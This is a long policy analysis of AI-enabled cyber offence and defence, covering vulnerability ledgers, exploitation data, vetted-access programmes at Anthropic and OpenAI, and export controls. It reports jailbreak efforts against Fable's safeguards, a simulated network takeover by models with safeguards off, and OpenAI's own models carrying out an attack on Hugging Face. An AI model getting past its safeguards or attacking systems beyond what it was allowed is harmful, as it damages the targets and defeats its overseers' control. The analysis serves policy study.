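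Even 4% is probably too low. VulnCheck's list of 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic is twice as long as the ledger's list of fixes, which suggests that the ledger is out of date. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair flaws in their own software without any entry in the ledger. More than 60% of the entries had appeared since early September, so some maintainers may have had only a few weeks to fix them. A later count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), gives 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws, or 12%. That article may have counted differently, but about seven in eight flaws still had no confirmed patch.

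The delay comes largely from people having to read the reports. By October, Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of its 29,000 candidates by hand. It then began sending unreviewed reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them, which shifted the reviewing to them without reducing it. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 in VulnCheck's tally, curl's maintainers rejected 19, confirmed 6 as minor flaws and had yet to judge 9. Maintainers have to establish that a reported flaw is harmless before rejecting it, while an attacker can discard a useless lead as soon as the exploit fails.

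The ledger also contains about 1,650 duplicates. Garrity had warned in September that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first, so some duplicates may be good news for users. But if other defenders can find these flaws, attackers probably can too.

In the example of the ten flaws, better searching favoured defenders only when more than half of the repairs reached the machine under attack. So far, open-source projects are far below that share for the flaws in Anthropic's ledger. Microsoft is much better placed because it employs the people who write its repairs and can send them out through automatic updates. The same model may therefore help defenders more than attackers in one company's software but do the reverse in a library maintained by two volunteers.

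### Harm done

VulnCheck puts the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, roughly the same as before, Clubic reported in November 2026 in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. If the number of recorded flaws doubles and that share stays the same, attackers are exploiting twice as many flaws.

Google's researchers use a different and much smaller count, which also rose. Greig reports that they found 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. They attribute the increase mainly to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches, and think AI tools may be making that easier. Neither count measures damage, because one exploited flaw can lead to a single break-in or to thousands.

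Attackers rarely exploit the flaws that AI is known to have found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) put the share at about 1% in July, and by November VulnCheck had seen attackers use only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity therefore doubts that these flaws are of much use to attackers. But researchers reported them so that maintainers could fix them, and successful fixes would also keep exploitation low. The figures would also leave out any flaw that a criminal found with AI.

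The evidence about attacks changed during the autumn. Saxe wrote in July that "the sky is not falling", and for some months officials saw nothing to contradict him. In early November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

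Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that these attackers use agent frameworks designed for testing defences, much as criminals took up Metasploit. They run the frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on commercial models obtained through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that the agents exploit no new kinds of weakness and are noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. It judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

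This supports Saxe's view that attackers can get what they need from open-weight models and that defenders should concentrate on basic weaknesses. It gives less support to his view that attackers have little to gain. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale. That attacker relied on commercial services and was the kind of person AI helps most.

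GAO concludes that AI magnifies attacks and strengthens defence, but it does not say which effect is larger. It also notes that no widely accepted criteria exist for measuring the offensive or defensive abilities of generative AI. One policy option it lists is to require human approval for consequential actions that an AI system starts. That would reduce the risk of a botched repair, but it would also make the difference in speed that worries Chismon part of policy.

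The latest warning concerns what models can do, which goes beyond what attackers have yet done with them. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December, responds to a new test by the AI Security Institute. The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, that followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

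Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Still, it thinks the latest models may, or even probably could, compromise some British companies' networks, especially those of companies that neglect basic standards. It also thinks these companies' defenders could probably detect the attack.

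The first half of Anthropic's forecast therefore looks sound. Flaws in open-source software are being found faster than they are fixed, and attacks that use AI are rising. Evidence from companies like Microsoft that control their own updates gives some support to the second half, in which defenders pull ahead, but attacks have not yet fallen. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the level of the Zero Energy test during 2027, and it now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours. In October the rating agency Moody's found that flaws already under attack typically take three months to patch.

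## Giving stronger capabilities only to vetted users

A penetration tester and a thief may send a code model the same request, but they differ in ways that a developer can check outside the conversation. The tester usually has an employer and a professional record, and would put both at risk by breaking the law. A developer can therefore screen users as well as requests, and give stronger capabilities only to people who pass.

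### Differential access

Screening users is part of a wider strategy called differential access, which shapes who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. Its proponents think developers focus too much on what an attacker could do with a model and too little on which defenders need it. Withholding a model from everybody can backfire, because a hostile state may build or steal a similar one and use it against organisations that have never tested their defences against anything as capable.

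A framework that proponents set out in June 2025 distinguishes three approaches.

| Approach | When it fits | What the developer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | The model's skills are modest, or open-weight models already match them | Releases the model openly and may subsidise selected defenders | Little oversight of users |
| Manage access | The risk is medium or fairly high | Checks identities and sets up tiers, with more capability in the higher ones | Slow and complicated, and may favour rich organisations |
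| Deny by default | The model could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state | Admits a few vetted defenders, or runs the model on their behalf | Most defenders go without |

The choice depends mainly on the model's skill. The framework borrows a scale from the AI Security Institute that runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (an expert's skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer tests several kinds of skill and uses the highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5.

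The developer also has to choose which defenders get access. The framework's criteria are how well an organisation could use the model and protect it from intruders, and how much harm an attack on that organisation would do. A company that makes a major operating system rates high on both. A water utility with no security staff rates high only on potential harm, so it may be better off if a security firm uses the model on its behalf.

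Suppose a developer has a model that finds complex flaws in code, and the developer wants to reduce flaws in widely used open-source libraries. The developer first gives the model to selected maintainers and security researchers who work on those libraries, so they can repair the libraries before the general release.

### One Anthropic model in two forms

Anthropic began with fairly tight restrictions. In April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of selected defenders and makers of critical software. By early June, Glasswing had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

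That month Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Everyone could use Fable 5, while Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, but organisations can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes for security and the life sciences.

Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on the company's attack tests while the classifiers were on, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short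 trial.

Anthropic says preventing every such technique is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and laborious enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps all traffic to both models for 30 days to help with detection.

### What Anthropic checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the current rules. The programme had one level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three.

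| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
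| Maximum users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and attest to security measures such as replacing the keys that connect its software to the model at least every seven days.

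Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can show that it belongs to FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or that it was recently credited with finding a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least a year of business registration, two testers with offensive security certificates, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or similar document. The organisation must also attest to background checks and control over its staff's devices.

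These checks establish who the users are and what they do for a living, but they provide much less evidence about whether a user has permission to attack a particular system. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic does not ask to see that approval before every test. Dishonest testers at an approved firm could still use the model to attack a company that never hired them.

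Some activities stay off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and mass destruction of data. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. But even a two-day wait is too long during an attack. Hugging Face's investigators ran into the safeguards while reconstructing an intrusion. To avoid this, the company would have needed approval before the intrusion began.

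### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, earlier in 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the models responded to requests about the same React flaw at three levels of access. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. For a verified user, it built a vulnerable practice server and an exploit that worked on it, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available to a smaller group, wrote the live attack and tried it on a practice server. The prompt named a website but included no proof that the user owned it.

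The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August. Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the filters that screen security requests, and is meant for most defensive work. Red adds models with special security training for finding new flaws, writing exploits and testing systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and legal declarations among the controls. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

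OpenAI measured how often each version completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model itself refuses these requests. The test did not cover incident response or code review, so it gives little evidence about how much Blue helps with them.

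Blue and Red differ mostly in which requests they will carry out. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on ExploitBench under the standard length limit and on a test of finding and reporting flaws. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, is largely restricting permission to use skills that its public model already has.

The newest model in the programme came out on 5 November. It went first to a small number of approved customers, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training meant to keep the model within the limits a researcher sets for a test.

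### Results so far

By September, thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. These figures show demand, but heavy token use does not necessarily produce many repairs.

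OpenAI has also published some of what GPT-5.6-Cyber found, including two flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could combine and more than 400 flaws in the kernel of a popular operating system that could give a user extra privileges. OpenAI's own staff ran these searches, so the results are evidence of the model's skill, not of what outside users achieve with it. In a statement that OpenAI chose to publish, one approved firm, SpecterOps, said the model took under a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved in weeks of occasional effort.

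For Glasswing, the best public record is Anthropic's ledger of open-source flaws, which shows few repairs but probably understates the benefit.

None of this tests the vetting itself. Testing it would require figures on how many approved users misused the models, how many dishonest applicants got through, and how many flaws approved users fixed that they would otherwise have missed.

### Stolen and misused access

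Criminals have strong reasons to want an approved account. To get one, they could invent a security firm, steal a real tester's login or bribe an employee. VKTR, a trade publication, ran a headline about a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Anthropic's most dangerous model within days of its launch. If the report is right, restricting the model to a short list of users did not keep outsiders out. The NCSC has also found attackers using commercial models through illegal resellers, though it did not say that the resold access came from the verification programmes.

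The risk grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. With *n* organisations, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5% for the 50 organisations in the early Glasswing, 18% for 200, and 86% for 2,000. A developer that admits more defenders must therefore expect some unauthorised people to gain access.

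Supporters can reply that a stolen account is much less dangerous than a stolen model. The developer can monitor the account and shut it off, and a hardware key makes the account hard to take over with a password alone. Anthropic's limit on users in the higher tiers and its seven-day limit on keys also reduce what a thief can do. These measures work less well against an approved tester who turns to crime, because the tester's normal work looks like an attack. But Anthropic has a record of the tester's employer, which can be held responsible.

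A trustworthy user can also lose control of the model. OpenAI's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and no vetting scheme would have excluded OpenAI. The company says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but it acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds the risk of models misbehaving as well as the risk of people misusing them. It advises approved users to run agents in isolated environments, define which systems the agents may access, and review risky actions before the agents take them.

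### Who gets left out

The early members of Glasswing included many organisations with large security teams. A volunteer who maintains a widely used library or a hospital in a poor country may need help more. If attackers get better tools while only large companies get better defences, everyone else is worse off than before.

Both developers have made entry easier. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers and independent researchers apply for Defense Access. But only organisations can get the higher tiers, so a volunteer who wants to develop exploits cannot apply alone for Red Team Access. Certificates, business records and paid plans are also harder to afford in some countries, even if the rules are the same everywhere.

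Money can help with part of the problem. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it aimed to have defenders use within six months. It is starting with the United States, where its priorities include water systems, local governments and small banks. It plans to include partner countries later. Much of the sum is access to OpenAI's own products, so the commitment may cost the company far less than $1 billion.

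Anthropic has a smaller programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026) reports that it offers up to $15 million in credits, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments.

Organisations can also benefit without using the model themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which security firms such as IBM and Palo Alto Networks use Daybreak on their customers' systems. The model stays with the firm, which agrees on the limits of the work and reviews the findings. This puts fewer accounts at risk, but the customer still has to pay the firm and find someone to make the repairs.

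Proponents of differential access would give priority to defenders whose work protects others. If a maintainer fixes a common library, clinics anywhere that use it get the repair with their next update. That is a good reason to favour maintainers over, say, a bank that will examine only its own software. Favouring maintainers does not help a clinic that never installs updates or still uses an old password.

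### A company as gatekeeper

Anthropic writes the criteria for its programme and judges the applications. It may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic judges that application too. A wrong decision could be expensive for a penetration testing firm whose competitors already have access.

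Deciding who counts as a defender is also partly political. Daybreak's users include defence and law enforcement organisations, some of which may break into computers as part of their work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, so a European company that tests power grids may need to satisfy American officials before using the model on European equipment.

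The companies' best defence is that they do not rely only on their own judgment. Anthropic accepts memberships, certificates and vulnerability credits that other institutions award, and publicly lists most of the evidence it looks for. Developers also cannot avoid deciding, because one that gives every user the same access is still choosing which defenders to turn away, with less information.

Those are good reasons to have a verification programme, but they don't require the company to make the final decision. An independent body could hear appeals from rejected applicants, and it would need to see only their evidence, not the model.

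Governments can override companies' decisions about who gets access. US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, before both returned with stronger safeguards (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

### How much time restriction buys

None of these controls stops an attacker who can download an equally good model. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), writing on the legal and security site Lawfare, took this to mean that governments no longer think they can confine offensive AI to well-meaning users. He argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot.

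The best estimate of the delay comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. According to The Decoder, AISI found in summer 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from a previous gap of six to ten months. AISI compared the models on separate tasks and in simulated networks.

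Safeguards on the open-weight models add little to that delay. The non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

An average lag of four to seven months from April 2026 would have let open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview between August and November. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to catch up, which means between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because it combines two different sets of tests, but it suggests that restricting a model gains more time when the model is far ahead of its rivals.

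Defenders can fix a fair number of flaws in four months, but not all of them. Anthropic's new 30-day deadline for serious flaws, plus the three months that Moody's found companies typically take to install a patch, adds up to about four months. If an approved user reports a flaw on the first day, a typical company would therefore have patched it just as an open-weight model might become able to find it. Flaws reported later, or in software that nobody maintains, would still be unpatched.

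The head start is best spent on work that can be finished quickly. A company that controls its own updates can search its most exposed products for flaws and release fixes within weeks. Other organisations can take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace weak passwords and install overdue patches. Judging by the NCSC's findings on recent AI-assisted attacks, many of them need these measures more than they need Mythos. Replacing old industrial equipment or an encryption standard takes years, so a few extra months will not help much with either.

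OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window". Each new closed model can give approved users another lead of a few months, so the window can reopen, although the term suggests a single opportunity. Defenders could keep that lead for as long as open-weight models stay behind. They benefit only if they repair the flaws they find before attackers' models become good enough to find the same ones.

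Developers might also try to extend vetting to open-weight models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some future models' parameters might be accessible only to verified users for approved purposes. This would let a hospital run a strong model on its own computers without sending private data to a developer. But one dishonest recipient could publish the parameters, and the developer could not take them back.

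### Compared with wide release under monitoring

The main alternative is to let everyone use the full model and watch for abuse, as Saxe proposes. Defenders would not have to apply and wait, small organisations would be included from the start, and nobody would have to decide in advance who counts as a defender.

This approach is weak because the response can come too late. Monitoring can reveal an attack after several suspicious requests, but Mythos Preview turned some patches into exploits within hours. The attacker may already have the exploit when the developer closes the account, and can then open another under a different name. Verification makes a ban more effective because a person has only one legal identity, though criminals can buy or forge others.

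Monitoring is therefore more useful when the developer knows who its users are, which is why both companies monitor their approved users. Wide release makes more sense for tasks such as searching source code, where defenders gain a lot and an attacker would still have more work to do. Checking users first is much easier to justify for writing exploits and attacking live systems, because a single success can do serious harm and far fewer people need the help.

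The line between unrestricted and restricted capabilities should move as open-weight models improve. Once anyone can download a model that writes a certain kind of exploit, requiring a passport and a two-week review for the same help delays defenders and hardly affects attackers. The framework's rule is to promote access at that point. A developer that follows it would need to test the best open-weight models regularly and lift restrictions on older capabilities, keeping verification only for what its newest models alone can do.

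## Laws that try to define the offensive part

A law against offensive uses of computer security has to define what it forbids in words that officials and courts can apply. Those words may stay in force for years while the technology changes, whereas a company can change what it lets people do with its model overnight. Governments have been trying to write such definitions for computer security since the Cold War.

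### Encryption on the weapons list

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1954, when its users were mostly armed forces and spies, the United States put it on the Munitions List of goods that nobody may export without the State Department's permission. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it too, but officials still worried that foreign enemies would use it to hide from American intelligence.

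In practice, the officials separated harmless encryption from dangerous encryption by key length. Companies could easily get permission to export products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape used them in the international edition of its web browser and used 128-bit keys in the American edition. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to search through them and read a message from the international edition in eight days. Many Americans also used the international edition because the American one was troublesome to get, so the export rule made them less secure too.

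The rule also treated the same knowledge differently depending on its form. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a disk containing the same code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export licensing system. He had written Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into an encryption method. A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file, and exporters could sell one freely because it hides nothing. Snuffle showed that a short program could turn a permitted tool into a forbidden one. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish it, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one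 in 1999, then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the hearing. The withdrawn opinion relied on programmers' ability to exchange ideas by reading source code. Nobody can do that with a model's parameter file, so the case gives developers of open-weight models only limited help.

The United States relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies could then export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys, and from about the start of 1999 they no longer had to make that promise. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government allowed exports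 of mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review, and lifted most restrictions on public source code.

The controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products for several years. They could not keep it from a determined foreigner, because Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP had been on the internet since 1991. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys the controls had allowed for export, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

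### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a non-binding agreement among 42 countries to coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Each country writes its own rules to carry it out. In December 2013 the members added "intrusion software" to the list of controlled items, mainly to stop Western companies from selling spyware to governments that persecute their critics.

Under their definition, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either take or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside.

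This is fairly close to the difference between a proof of concept and an exploit, since the definition covers a message that takes control of a server but not one that merely crashes it.

The drafters controlled the products that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and also the "technology", meaning the technical information, for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone with an infected phone would then have needed a licence to carry it abroad. The control on technology caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a serious flaw often has to explain to the software's maker how an attacker could use it to gain full control. That explanation is information for developing intrusion software, and the maker may be in another country.

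In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of the rule that required licences for nearly every destination except Canada. Researchers objected that it covered penetration testing tools, reports of flaws and payments to people who find them. Google said it might need thousands, possibly tens of thousands, of licences because its security engineers work in several countries, and even a conversation in a California office could count as an export if one of the people in it was a foreigner. The department withdrew the proposal and the United States went back to renegotiate.

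In December 2017 the members agreed on two exemptions from the controls on technology. One covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The other covers exchanging information needed to respond to an attack. The members also exempted products that only deliver updates authorised by the owner or administrator. They had failed to separate offensive from defensive uses by content, so they used recipient and purpose instead. The same description of an exploit can therefore need a licence when it goes to a spyware company but not when it goes to the software's maintainer.

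The controls had little effect on some of the companies they targeted. Italy gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after leaked documents exposed the company's customers.

These controls would probably not cover most code models either. The ones on products apply only if the product is specially designed or modified to generate or deliver intrusion software. A model that learned to write exploits as a by-product of general training doesn't obviously fit that description, though one trained specially for the task, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, might.

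### Defining a dangerous model

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as an AI model trained on broad data, generally without human labels, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many fields. The model also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One of the order's three examples was a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets.

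Two details of this wording were well chosen. The order put discovery and exploitation together, so a tool that only finds flaws would not clearly have qualified. It also counted a model even if its developer had added safeguards, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have had the same status.

However, nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous until it exists, so the order used a measure that officials could check earlier. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the Commerce Department set a better test. The number of operations is easy to establish, but it is a poor measure of how much a model could help with attacks. Better methods could produce an equally skilled model with fewer operations, and a model with an enormous amount of training might be good mainly at translation.

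The order required developers to report their plans and test results but didn't forbid them to release anything. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. A week earlier, the outgoing administration had announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models above the same threshold, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the rule.

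### The order of 12 June 2026

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber skills. The order states that nothing in the section setting up the scheme authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

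Ten days later, after researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law. In a letter that Anthropic received on 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

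Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, in which the government privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. Export rules normally apply to everyone who sells a listed product. Commerce had used such letters before, for example to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this case the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

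The letter applied to people inside the United States through the doctrine of deemed exports, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

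Lutnick's letter relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds both uses novel. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer never receives the software or its source code. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which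 suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. Commerce had also based a requirement covering every foreigner on a rule about a few countries' intelligence services. The firm accepts that the models' reported offensive skills gave the government some factual grounds for concern.

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. The question about other models matters most for judging whether the order drew a sensible line, and Anthropic's own tests suggested that other models could do the same work.

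The government lifted the controls in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff also regained access, but the requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Frenkel and Swanson of the *New York Times*, his letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for this and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for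 joint research. Users could access Fable 5 again from 1 July.

The order separated offence from defence poorly because it named two products and one class of people. It took a defensive tool away from a Canadian security team, but would have let an American criminal keep lawful access if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Anthropic had the most at stake, but it chose to negotiate and never tested the government's legal theory in court.

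### Whether a general rule followed

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he expected more rules on frontier models. He also said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary scheme. A developer might reasonably conclude that the scheme is not really voluntary. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, HSF Kramer, raises the same concern.

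In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts chip exports and the computing power that foreign data centres may supply to Chinese companies, among others. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. None of the measures in its summary requires a licence for foreigners to use an American model, so no general rule of that kind has followed the June letter.

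In August, the White House showed companies a voluntary framework that it doesn't plan to publish. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. A month later, one source told Axios that the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean" (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026). Such vagueness is tolerable in a voluntary scheme between people who talk regularly, but it becomes a problem once a company can face an export order for guessing wrong.

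The framework leaves out open-weight models. A consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 2023. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the group. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents.

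The act contains little about hacking, but a code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 names "cyber offence" as one of four risks that developers must always assess. The code describes this as helping with large, sophisticated attacks, for example by lowering the barriers for attackers or automating the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. The code lets developers set their own levels of acceptable risk, which they must justify, so the EU has mostly avoided drawing the line in law.

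The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer whose model wrote exploits on request could face an order much like the June order, but under a published law, with a stated procedure and a right to go to court.

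| Rule | Which models | Open-weight models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Large models with dangerous skills; reporting above 10²⁶ operations | Included | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Diffusion Rule | Above 10²⁶ operations | Excluded | Never enforced, now repealed |
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Included | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US framework of 2026 | "State-of-the-art" models with national security risks | Excluded | Voluntary |

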